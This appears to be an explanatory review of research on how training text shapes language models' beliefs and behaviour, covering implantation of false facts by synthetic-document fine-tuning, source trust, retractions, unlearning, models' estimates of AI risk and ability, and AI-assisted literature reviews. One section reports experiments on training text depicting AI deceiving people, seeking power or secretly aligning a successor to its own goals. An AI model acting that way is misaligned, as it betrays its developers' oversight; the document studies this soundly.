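The researchers tested the resulting belief in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the model. In one test they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and in another it had to defend its view against Claude 4 Sonnet over four rounds of debate. Third, they examined the model's internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones based on that activity.

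The model used most of the invented facts in tasks and defended them when challenged. Standard probes also classified most of them as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model to look for any internal difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements. The results depended on how plausible each invented fact was.

| Kind of invented fact | Example | Under challenge | Could the strict probe detect it? |
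|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| An event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two of five cases |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Yes |

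The model often treated the events after the cutoff as plausible before any training, which makes the success with them less impressive. Detection by the probe also doesn't prove disbelief. The invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on such quirks.

A model's belief could also change with the question. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Longer reasoning seldom made a difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six invented facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and prompted it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. It changed its position between the start and end of its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models believed the invented facts at least as firmly as smaller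 ones did.

Giving the model a false fact in its instructions, without training, worked less well. The model used the fact in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

### How many documents does it take?

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or between one and five million tokens. Obvious falsehoods needed more. With the amount of training held constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents many times produced about the same belief in the more plausible facts. For one obvious falsehood, though, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000.

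Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained only on paraphrases of one text still gave the false answer to direct questions, but was much less likely to use the false claim in related reasoning than a model trained on varied documents. They did not test real retellings, but news stories, reviews and forum posts about the same AI study differ more than paraphrases do. A model trained on them may therefore apply the claim more widely than one trained on many copies of a press release.

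The researchers began with documents that were vague, contradicted the invented world in places and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic did little. If this carries over to real text, a model is more likely to believe "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" than a careful sentence with three conditions attached, because the shorter claim is direct and every repetition agrees with it.

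The facts' initial plausibility also predicted how well the method would work. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured how much probability it put on the false answer. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility out of ten was a much weaker predictor.

### Does the source matter?

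Slocum and colleagues tested whether a source's authority affects how strongly the model believes a claim. They rewrote their documents in three ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed every name and affiliation. Belief was about the same in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and others that found models favour formal, well-written text when training documents conflict, which would be consistent with this reduction.

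Even an explicit warning had little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In one version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Belief in the obvious falsehoods fell, but belief in the others hardly changed. The models could recognise the warning when asked about it, so they had understood it but learned the content anyway.

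Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models *can* learn to rely more on some sources. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, in two stages. The first stage taught it which of two sources was reliable:

1. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".
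2. They wrote short definitions linking each alias to a person. Each began with one of two tags, which were meaningless strings of letters standing for two sources.
3. They added questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so "xyz" had been a queen. If it had the unreliable tag, the answers did not fit.

In the second stage, the model saw new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions or answers about the new aliases. When the researchers then tested it on such questions, its answers followed the definitions with the reliable tag more often, although only the tag's record in the first stage distinguished them.

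The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. When the tags in the first stage were unrelated to which definitions were right, the model treated both tags the same. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model depended on them too heavily and relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore be especially likely to learn the occasional mistakes of a source with a good record. The effect appeared only in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

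It is still unclear why this happens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main suggestion concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag adjusted the model in a direction more similar to the one for learning the matching answers, so each such definition also improved the answers. It is also unclear why the model did best on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

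Several differences could explain why source mattered in this experiment but not in the one by Slocum and colleagues:

- Pythia could check each tag against answers in the same training data. Llama had nothing in its fine-tuning data that would show whether a named university tended to be right.
- The tag was at the start of a very short definition. A university's name was a few words in a document of about 500 tokens that was otherwise unchanged.
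- All 40,000 of Llama's documents supported the same claim. With that much agreement, belief may have been so strong already that a small effect of the source could not show.

The missing track record can't be the whole explanation, because Llama had surely learned from pretraining what it means to call a document false, yet the warnings still made little difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". Direct questions about an alias showed that their model had learned the "is" statements better, but questions about facts such as where the person had lived did not.

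Neither experiment shows whether commercial models learn to trust a paper on arXiv more than an aggregator's summary of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and say the next step is to look for the effect in real language models' training data. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) report that models favour governments and newspapers over individuals and social media when the conflicting sources are in the prompt, but that repeating the less credible claim can reverse this preference.

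### Do corrections register?

Retractions are a useful test of whether models learn corrections, because journals withdraw papers publicly on known dates. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models on 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. He gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

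| Model | Said the paper had been retracted | Said it had not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% | 88% |

The models had learned something about retractions, since all three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would have produced fewer than one such agreement. From titles and abstracts, they wrongly called valid papers retracted in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers. But their explanations for correct answers were usually wrong. Gemma 3 said that one paper on superconductors had been retracted because of fabricated data, while the journal's notice cited problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

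The test probably understates what the models had learned. Thelwall used a single prompt, which told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and an abstract written before a retraction can't mention it. Many of the wrong answers said only that the text provided gave no sign of a retraction. A question such as "What happened to this paper?" might have led the models to use more of what they had learned, just as Slocum and colleagues got different answers about gravity from different questions. The models were also offline, whereas a chatbot with web search can look up a paper's status, though it may not always do so.

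People who ask about a topic seldom ask whether each paper behind the answer has been retracted. Thelwall cites his earlier work, which suggested that offline models might never take retractions into account when answering such questions. A model that can recall a retraction only when asked about it will still repeat the withdrawn finding.

Developers could also try to remove a claim that a model has already learned, which is known as unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested several unlearning methods in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They took scientific claims from papers in the Dolma corpus, including 141 from papers that journals later retracted, and wrote two sets of questions about them, each worded differently. They then trained a model to stop giving the original answers to one set. If the training had removed a claim, the model should also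 have failed the questions about it in the other set.

The table shows two of their results for claims from retracted papers. It gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original claim and the score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

| Model | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
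| Olmo 3 7B, after | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

Olmo mostly lost the answers to the questions it had practised but kept the claim. This was the usual result, and Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying knowledge. Llama did worse on both sets of questions, but the different method used on it also lowered its MMLU score by almost 14 points, a large loss for removing 141 claims.

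Adding text may work better than removing it. Slocum and colleagues' training made Llama represent the invented facts as true and the original facts as false. The same method could presumably replace a retracted claim with its correction, but it took thousands of documents that all agreed, and most retractions and updates get far less coverage than that.

### From invented facts to real disputes about AI

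The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents applies to concentrated fine-tuning and is not a general estimate of how many articles it takes to convince a language model of something. Invented documents made up half of the text in Slocum and colleagues' main fine-tuning, which came after all of the model's other training. In pretraining, articles about any one AI study would be a tiny fraction of billions of documents, and text that contradicts them would be mixed in. In early versions of the method, concentrated training also made models bring up the invented fact in conversations that had little to do with it. The researchers mostly fixed this by adding ordinary web pages to the training text and a special marker at the start of each invented document.

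Plausibility may also work differently in pretraining. Llama had already learned a great deal about baking and gravity before it encountered the invented claims. Pretraining usually mixes old and new documents, so a model doesn't form settled beliefs about AI from older articles before it is trained on newer ones. Older articles could still have more influence because there are more of them.

Conflicting claims about AI are also often less clear-cut than a choice between 350°F and 450°F. "GPT-4o mini did badly on these cases without tools" and "a later model did well on them with tools" can both be true. They seem to conflict only when the models' names and the settings are left out. A model that learns both shortened versions might answer differently depending on how the question is worded, as Llama did about gravity. None of these experiments tested this, because they all used claims that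 were simply right or wrong.

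## What do language models say about AI capabilities and risks?

Several studies have asked fully trained models about AI. They address three separate questions: what models say about AI in general, how well a model predicts its own performance, and whether training on text about AI changes a model's behaviour. A model may describe AI as less capable than it is and still predict that it will finish a task it can't do.

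### A 10% risk of catastrophe

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The models had no web access. Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers so he could compare the models' answers with theirs.

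| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' answers show more concern than the researchers' by the median but less by the mean, so a news story could report either result.

The difference in spread is much clearer. Each model's figure is an average of five runs, which narrows the spread a little, but Kauk's data on variation between runs imply a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points for single answers, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

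Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published text, including the researchers' own survey answers. In 18% of the models' explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If so, 10% is roughly an average of what people have written, adjusted by the later training that shapes how a model answers. The 241 answers would then be far from 241 independent opinions, and people who consult chatbots may wrongly believe there is a consensus.

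Kauk leaves open another explanation, that models are beginning to draw on some knowledge of what they can do. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those that cost $16. Newer models also agreed more closely with one another, though Kauk points out that this may be because they share more training data. Newer models are generally more capable, but he found no association between release date and the estimate after adjusting for price and other factors. That gives this explanation little support, though it doesn't rule it out, since a more capable model could also be safer. He suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether it still gives a similar figure.

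Kauk used a single English prompt. After the question, it described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe and asked the model to pick the most likely. The descriptions came from a different source, and the researchers had not seen them when they answered their survey. Mentioning bioterrorism and power-seeking machines could push the models' estimates up. The models picked loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers.

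Nobody knows the true probability, so the 10% figure can't be called an overclaim or an underclaim. It is better evidence of how similar models' answers are than of whether those answers are right.

### Do these answers count as beliefs?

Kauk warns that "model outputs are not beliefs". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise advises against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. But if a belief is only what a model consistently asserts and relies on, researchers can test for one by checking whether the model's answers to different questions are consistent. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds seems not to rely on its own estimate.

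Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They took 500 cases from each domain and gave the models 16 different requests about each case. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its degree of belief about the case, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers.

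For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. A model's stated probability was also a fairly good measure of the inferred belief, especially in strong models.

This gives some support to Kauk's method of asking for a number, at least for the strongest of his 241 models. But none of Smolin and Wilder's cases was about AI, and their models had a patient's data or a game transcript to work from, while Kauk's had only a very broad question. Single answers from Kauk's models were moderately reliable, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 means no variation between runs of the same model. He also did not check whether a model that answers 10% makes other choices that fit a 10% risk.

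### Do models know how capable AI is now?

Questions about the current state of AI, unlike questions about the risk of extinction, have answers that can be looked up. Researchers could test a model without web access by asking which system is the most capable today, or what the best score on a certain benchmark is. Very few such direct tests seem to exist.

The closest evidence comes from *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies using language models in place of expert panels to estimate risks. It checked whether the models had memorised the results they were supposed to estimate by having them state from memory how often various AI agents succeeded on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.1's error was 18.9 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's was 13.4. The errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points when the models could see information about other agents, so they estimated the scores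 much better from context than from memory. Some of the results came out after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have recalled them. The size of the errors also doesn't show whether the models guessed too high or too low.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict another model's score on the same benchmark. Its median error was 3.50 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it didn't. This suggests it had learned something useful about the named systems, whether actual scores or only reputations. But it could also infer from the five scores roughly how good current models were, so a test of its unaided knowledge would have to leave those scores out.

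Models are also unreliable about where their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' published cutoffs with the ones models state. Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff at April 2024, nine months before Anthropic's date. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the gap was 19 months. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Nano Banana, which described December 2024 as in the future although its training data ran to June 2025. This may be partly because training corpora contain relatively little text about the months just before a cutoff. A model that dates its own knowledge too early is likely to present an older system as the latest one.

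There is weaker evidence that models expect progress to be slow. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when certain scientific advances would be published. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by 5 months (Llama 3.3) to 36 months (GPT-4o). GPT-5.4 was 9.5 months late. Part of this lateness comes from the test's design. Every advance had been published by March 2026, so GPT-5.4 could guess years too late but only a few months too early without naming a date before its own cutoff. The advances also came from eight scientific disciplines, so the result is not specifically about AI.

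Other evidence shows that models overrate AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models without web access. When asked for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what kind of company to start, the models included an AI-related option in 75% of their lists and usually put it first. That could be good advice, so the paper also compared the models' salary estimates with official US records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI one, and changing nothing else, raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference between the matched jobs was 2.7%.

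Trabelsi and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that models are pessimistic about everything to do with AI, although a model could rate AI highly as a career and still rate the abilities of AI systems poorly. The text models learn from includes years of negative results on old systems, but also years of product launches and investment news.

However good its training text, a language model can't learn from it about systems released after its training cutoff. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public benchmark scores up to May 2026, and the five most capable models in their data include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. GPT-5.4 is also among the five, but Wu and colleagues give its cutoff as August 2025, so it cannot have learned about those three in training. If someone asks it without web search which AI system is the most capable, even an answer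 that perfectly summarizes its training data will name an older model. This example illustrates how fast the facts can change, but doesn't measure models' actual answers.

Search can fill the gap left by a training cutoff, so what a chatbot can report depends on the whole product, including whether it looks things up and how anyone checks what it finds. Lin criticises the AI policies of some academic publishers for suggesting that a cutoff by itself leaves a chatbot with an incomplete picture.

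A proper test of what models know about AI from training would need several features:

- The questions would have dated, published answers, such as the best score on a benchmark under stated settings, or whether any AI system had yet done a certain task. Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would expose a model that always says AI can't.
- Every question would ask about a specific date. Errors about a date well before the cutoff would show what the model had failed to learn, while errors about today would also include what has happened since.
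- Testers would record whether each estimate was too high or too low, and not just how far off it was.
- The same models would answer similar questions about another fast-changing subject, such as battery prices. If they were equally out of date there, the problem would not be specific to text about AI.

Testers would also have to vary the wording and tell the models today's date in only some runs. The results would show whether models underestimate current AI and by how much. For now, the way training data is put together makes it reasonable to suspect that they do, but there is little direct evidence either way.

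### Can a model predict its own performance?

Researchers know far more about how models judge their own chances on a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on 1,140 short programming tasks. Before attempting each task, the model estimated its probability of success. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

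In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of nine contracts. Each was a programming task that earned $1 if the model solved it and cost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident even after seeing their own failures. Their decisions were sensible given the probabilities of success they had stated, so their errors came from overestimating those probabilities.

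Models were still overconfident on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, ten models re-estimated their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, even on tasks they would go on to fail, though their confidence rose more slowly on those. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models with a reasoning mode estimated their chances no better than models without one.

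The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Barkan and colleagues had to turn reasoning off in the first two experiments, because otherwise a model could have solved the task in its reasoning before giving an estimate. They also didn't compare the models with people, who are often overconfident about their own work too.

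A model's prediction about itself may not draw on self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares how six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models said they would behave with how they did behave. The frontier models' predictions were hardly better than the smaller models'. They were also just as accurate when the question no longer mentioned the model itself, and they fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own. The frontier models seemed to have a better idea of how AI assistants behave in general, but not of their own peculiarities. This counts against Kauk's suggestion that recent models' risk estimates might rest partly on what they know about themselves, although his question was about the future of AI, not a model's habits.

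*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a related task. Three models proposed and made changes to machine-learning programs. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then predicted how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. The three models that had proposed changes were no more optimistic about their own than about other models' changes.

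Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models "systematically underestimate" the size of the changes. It would be easy to cite this as evidence that AI models underrate AI research, but the figures don't support that. The claim rests on a line fitted to the predictions as a function of the actual changes. For Opus 5.5, the slope of this line is 0.61, so an actual change of 1 unit goes with a predicted change of only 0.61. But every imperfect forecaster gets a slope below 1 this way, because some of the largest changes are surprises. One can instead ask how large the actual change tends to be for a given prediction. The slope of that line is the share of variance explained, *R*², divided by the first slope:

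0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

For each extra unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change rose by 0.80 units. For the other four models, it rose by between 0.62 and 0.72 units. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large. Even if they had underestimated the changes, that would not have been the same as pessimism, because half of the ideas were meant to lower the score.

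If models do turn out to have an outdated, pessimistic view of AI in general, that would be consistent with their overconfidence about themselves, because the two judgements have different subjects and draw on different information. When a model is asked whether AI can fix software bugs, it can repeat what it learned from articles about earlier systems. When it is asked whether it will fix a particular bug, it can examine the bug, but its training data contains almost nothing about its own record because tests of a model are published after its training ends. For example, a model might estimate that AI can fix 30% of a set of bugs when the best system can fix 80%, and predict that it will fix 70% itself when it actually fixes 50%. It would then have underestimated AI by 50 percentage points and overestimated itself by 20.

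Its two answers, 30% and 70%, are inconsistent, but a model may never have to reconcile them because people rarely ask both questions in one conversation, so the two errors could coexist. Barkan and colleagues asked only about the models' own chances, so their study doesn't show that any model makes both errors.

### Does text about AI change how models behave?

Text about AI might affect what a model does as well as what it says. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one version's documents, for instance by deceiving people or seeking power, and well in the other's.

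The researchers then gave each version over 4,000 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' official goals or secretly make it faithful to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article-based scenarios. They didn't cover situations like those in the textbook-based scenarios, so the researchers could use these to test whether an effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

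| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean the model's choices became more random, not worse. The drop to 31% when text about AI was filtered out is harder to explain this way. But the filter also removed stories about evil robots and other hostile non-human characters, so the result doesn't show that research or news about AI was responsible.

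All four versions then went through the same further training, which taught them to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The good examples still helped after this training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with added bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. But when they added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

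Tice and colleagues write in their abstract that the effects of both kinds of document "are dampened, but persist" through later training. But in their main experiment, the effect of including bad examples throughout pretraining had reversed by the end of training. Someone who cites only the abstract could easily report that stories about dangerous AI make models permanently worse.

The good examples also had a similar effect when they were added only in the last 1% or so of pretraining. The rate after the later training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. They lowered average scores on seven ability tests by only two to four percentage points.

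These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting as an agent. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much of a difference was due to chance in training. The models' later training was also simpler than what leading developers use and mostly targeted other kinds of harm, such as toxic language. More thorough training might remove the differences or preserve them.

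The experiment tested whether a model behaves well, so it doesn't show how training on claims about AI's *abilities* would affect its performance. A model trained on thousands of statements that AI cannot diagnose patients might refuse to try, give up sooner, or do as well as it would have otherwise. The same method could test this by replacing the stories about good and bad conduct with invented documents about AI succeeding or failing at a task.

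## Where do AI-assisted literature reviews go wrong?

To write a literature review, reviewers search for studies on a question, select the relevant ones, read them, weigh them against each other and write up what they show together. Language models can help with each step, and research agents do all of them, running their own web searches and writing a report with citations. Anyone who reviews findings about AI this way starts from literature that already omits many of the conditions under which the findings were obtained, and the tools can leave out more. The tools do worse at some steps than others, and at some they do better than people.

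### Searching by abstract

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested PubMed and four AI tools (ChatGPT-5, Consensus, Elicit and Scite) against four cardiology reviews that people had conducted. At least one tool found 33 of the 59 primary references from those reviews, and none found the other 26. The tools returned only about ten articles per query, which explains some of the misses.

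The articles ChatGPT-5 found had a median of 130 citations, compared with 31 for those PubMed found. A search tool that favours highly cited papers will repeat the biases of the researchers who cited them. In the citation network Greenberg traced, such a tool would mostly have found the four papers that supported the claim about β amyloid and missed the six that didn't.

Many tools use only titles and abstracts at this stage. According to *PARNESS* (2026), one research system uses only abstracts because the interface it uses to find papers provides nothing more. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) points out that a relevant paper can then look unrelated to the question, because abstracts give the main result and often omit other critical details. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) measured the effect of adding passages from full texts, using research on a slime mould. When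 the cited abstract lacked the evidence for a claim, the added passages improved the results for 46.6% of queries and worsened them for 8.0%.

The effect is probably larger for AI findings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that abstracts almost never report whether a model's reasoning mode was on, so searching abstracts for tests with reasoning on will miss nearly all of them.

### Can AI pick the right studies?

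Reviewers next screen the search results for studies that meet their criteria. A screener's sensitivity is the share of eligible studies it keeps, and its specificity is the share of ineligible ones it rejects. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that a system called otto-SR, tested on 32,357 records from five reviews, had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Both had a specificity of about 98%. If 100 of 10,000 records were eligible, otto-SR would keep about 97 of them and the researchers about 82, and each would also keep roughly 200 ineligible records.

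The system then repeated and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, so the difference doesn't mean that the authors overlooked 50. After two people had checked the system's output, two results became statistically significant and one was no longer significant.

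Other screening tools have done less well. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 15 models had a combined sensitivity of 81% (95% interval 62% to 92%), although individual studies report 96% to 100%. According to the full title of *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), the models were reported to perform well "but rarely with verifiable safeguards".

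Even a perfect screener applies only the criteria it is given. If those criteria don't cover which model a study tested and when that model came out, a 2026 paper about GPT-3.5 will pass as recent evidence.

### Reading the papers

Reviewers then extract the details they need from each paper. otto-SR did this with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on extracting 22 items from each of 91 papers about AI. The models got 88.9% to 92.9% of the simple categories right, but only 2.7% to 15.5% of the items that required clinical judgement or information from several sections.

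Those low scores partly reflect the marking, which required an exact match with the experts' answer. All four models scored zero for recording the paper's main performance metric because the experts had recorded it in a different form. Still, a review of AI findings needs information scattered over several sections, since the model version may be in the methods, the settings in an appendix and the score in a table.

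A tool that reads only abstracts can't extract details that abstracts leave out. Abstracts can also misrepresent the paper. *Less is More* (2026) lists biomedical studies that found abstracts reporting different numbers from the full text, omitting harms, or drawing conclusions stronger than the evidence.

Full texts don't always improve the result, however. *Affinage* (2026) describes a comparison of full texts and abstracts as sources for summaries of what genes do. Full texts produced 16.2% more findings at about 15 times the cost, but an AI judge rated the resulting summaries no better. The researchers could get the full text of only about 46% of the cited papers. In *MagTrace* (2026), by contrast, an agent that searched repeatedly and read open-access papers scored 0.839 on questions about 18 magnetic materials, compared with 0.676 for a simple search of abstracts and 0.548 for the same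 model answering from memory. But the agent also searched more, so the full texts may not explain all of the improvement.

The difference may come from the information each task needs, since an abstract often states what a gene does but seldom gives the settings of an AI test.

### Does the source support the sentence?

A research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another. One reads the search results, another writes notes and a third assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They checked sentences from each step of three open-source systems against the text that step received. The table shows the share of sentences with a mistake.

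| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from a document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summaries of a single document were mostly sound, but AI-Q's summaries were much worse, probably because it summarised all the documents from a search together. The figures also count missing or incomplete citations as mistakes, so they are not rates of false statements. The systems also differ in the strength of the models they use for each step. TrajectoryKit, for example, uses a small model throughout.

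Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, examined finished reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But an AI judge found that the cited page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

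A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it, but Onweller and colleagues call this measure "factual accuracy", which could lead people to say that AI reports are wrong about half the time. The scoring was also strict. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and checked each cited page separately, so a sentence that combined two sources could fail against both.

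Results on other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

OpenScholar, a system built to answer questions from scientific papers, matched experts' citation accuracy, according to the abstract reproduced in infoDOCKET's *research paper synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026). Experts preferred its answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time, or 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. Without OpenScholar, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but people will probably repeat this last figure as a 2026 finding about AI.

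### Weighing sources that disagree

A reviewer who finds conflicting claims has to decide which to trust. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. The models had to choose between the two values, and the researchers measured how much the sources' names changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, and favored individuals and social media users least.

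The researchers then had social media contradict a government agency and presented the social media claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points | Government |

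Seeing the text twice had a much larger effect than having it come from two people. This is a serious weakness when one finding has many reposts. Suppose a study is three times as likely to report failure if AI can't do the task as if it can. Five independent studies that report failure multiply the odds that AI can't do the task by 3⁵, or 243. One such study and four reposts of it multiply the odds by only 3, because the reposts add no new test. A model that counts appearances would treat the two cases alike.

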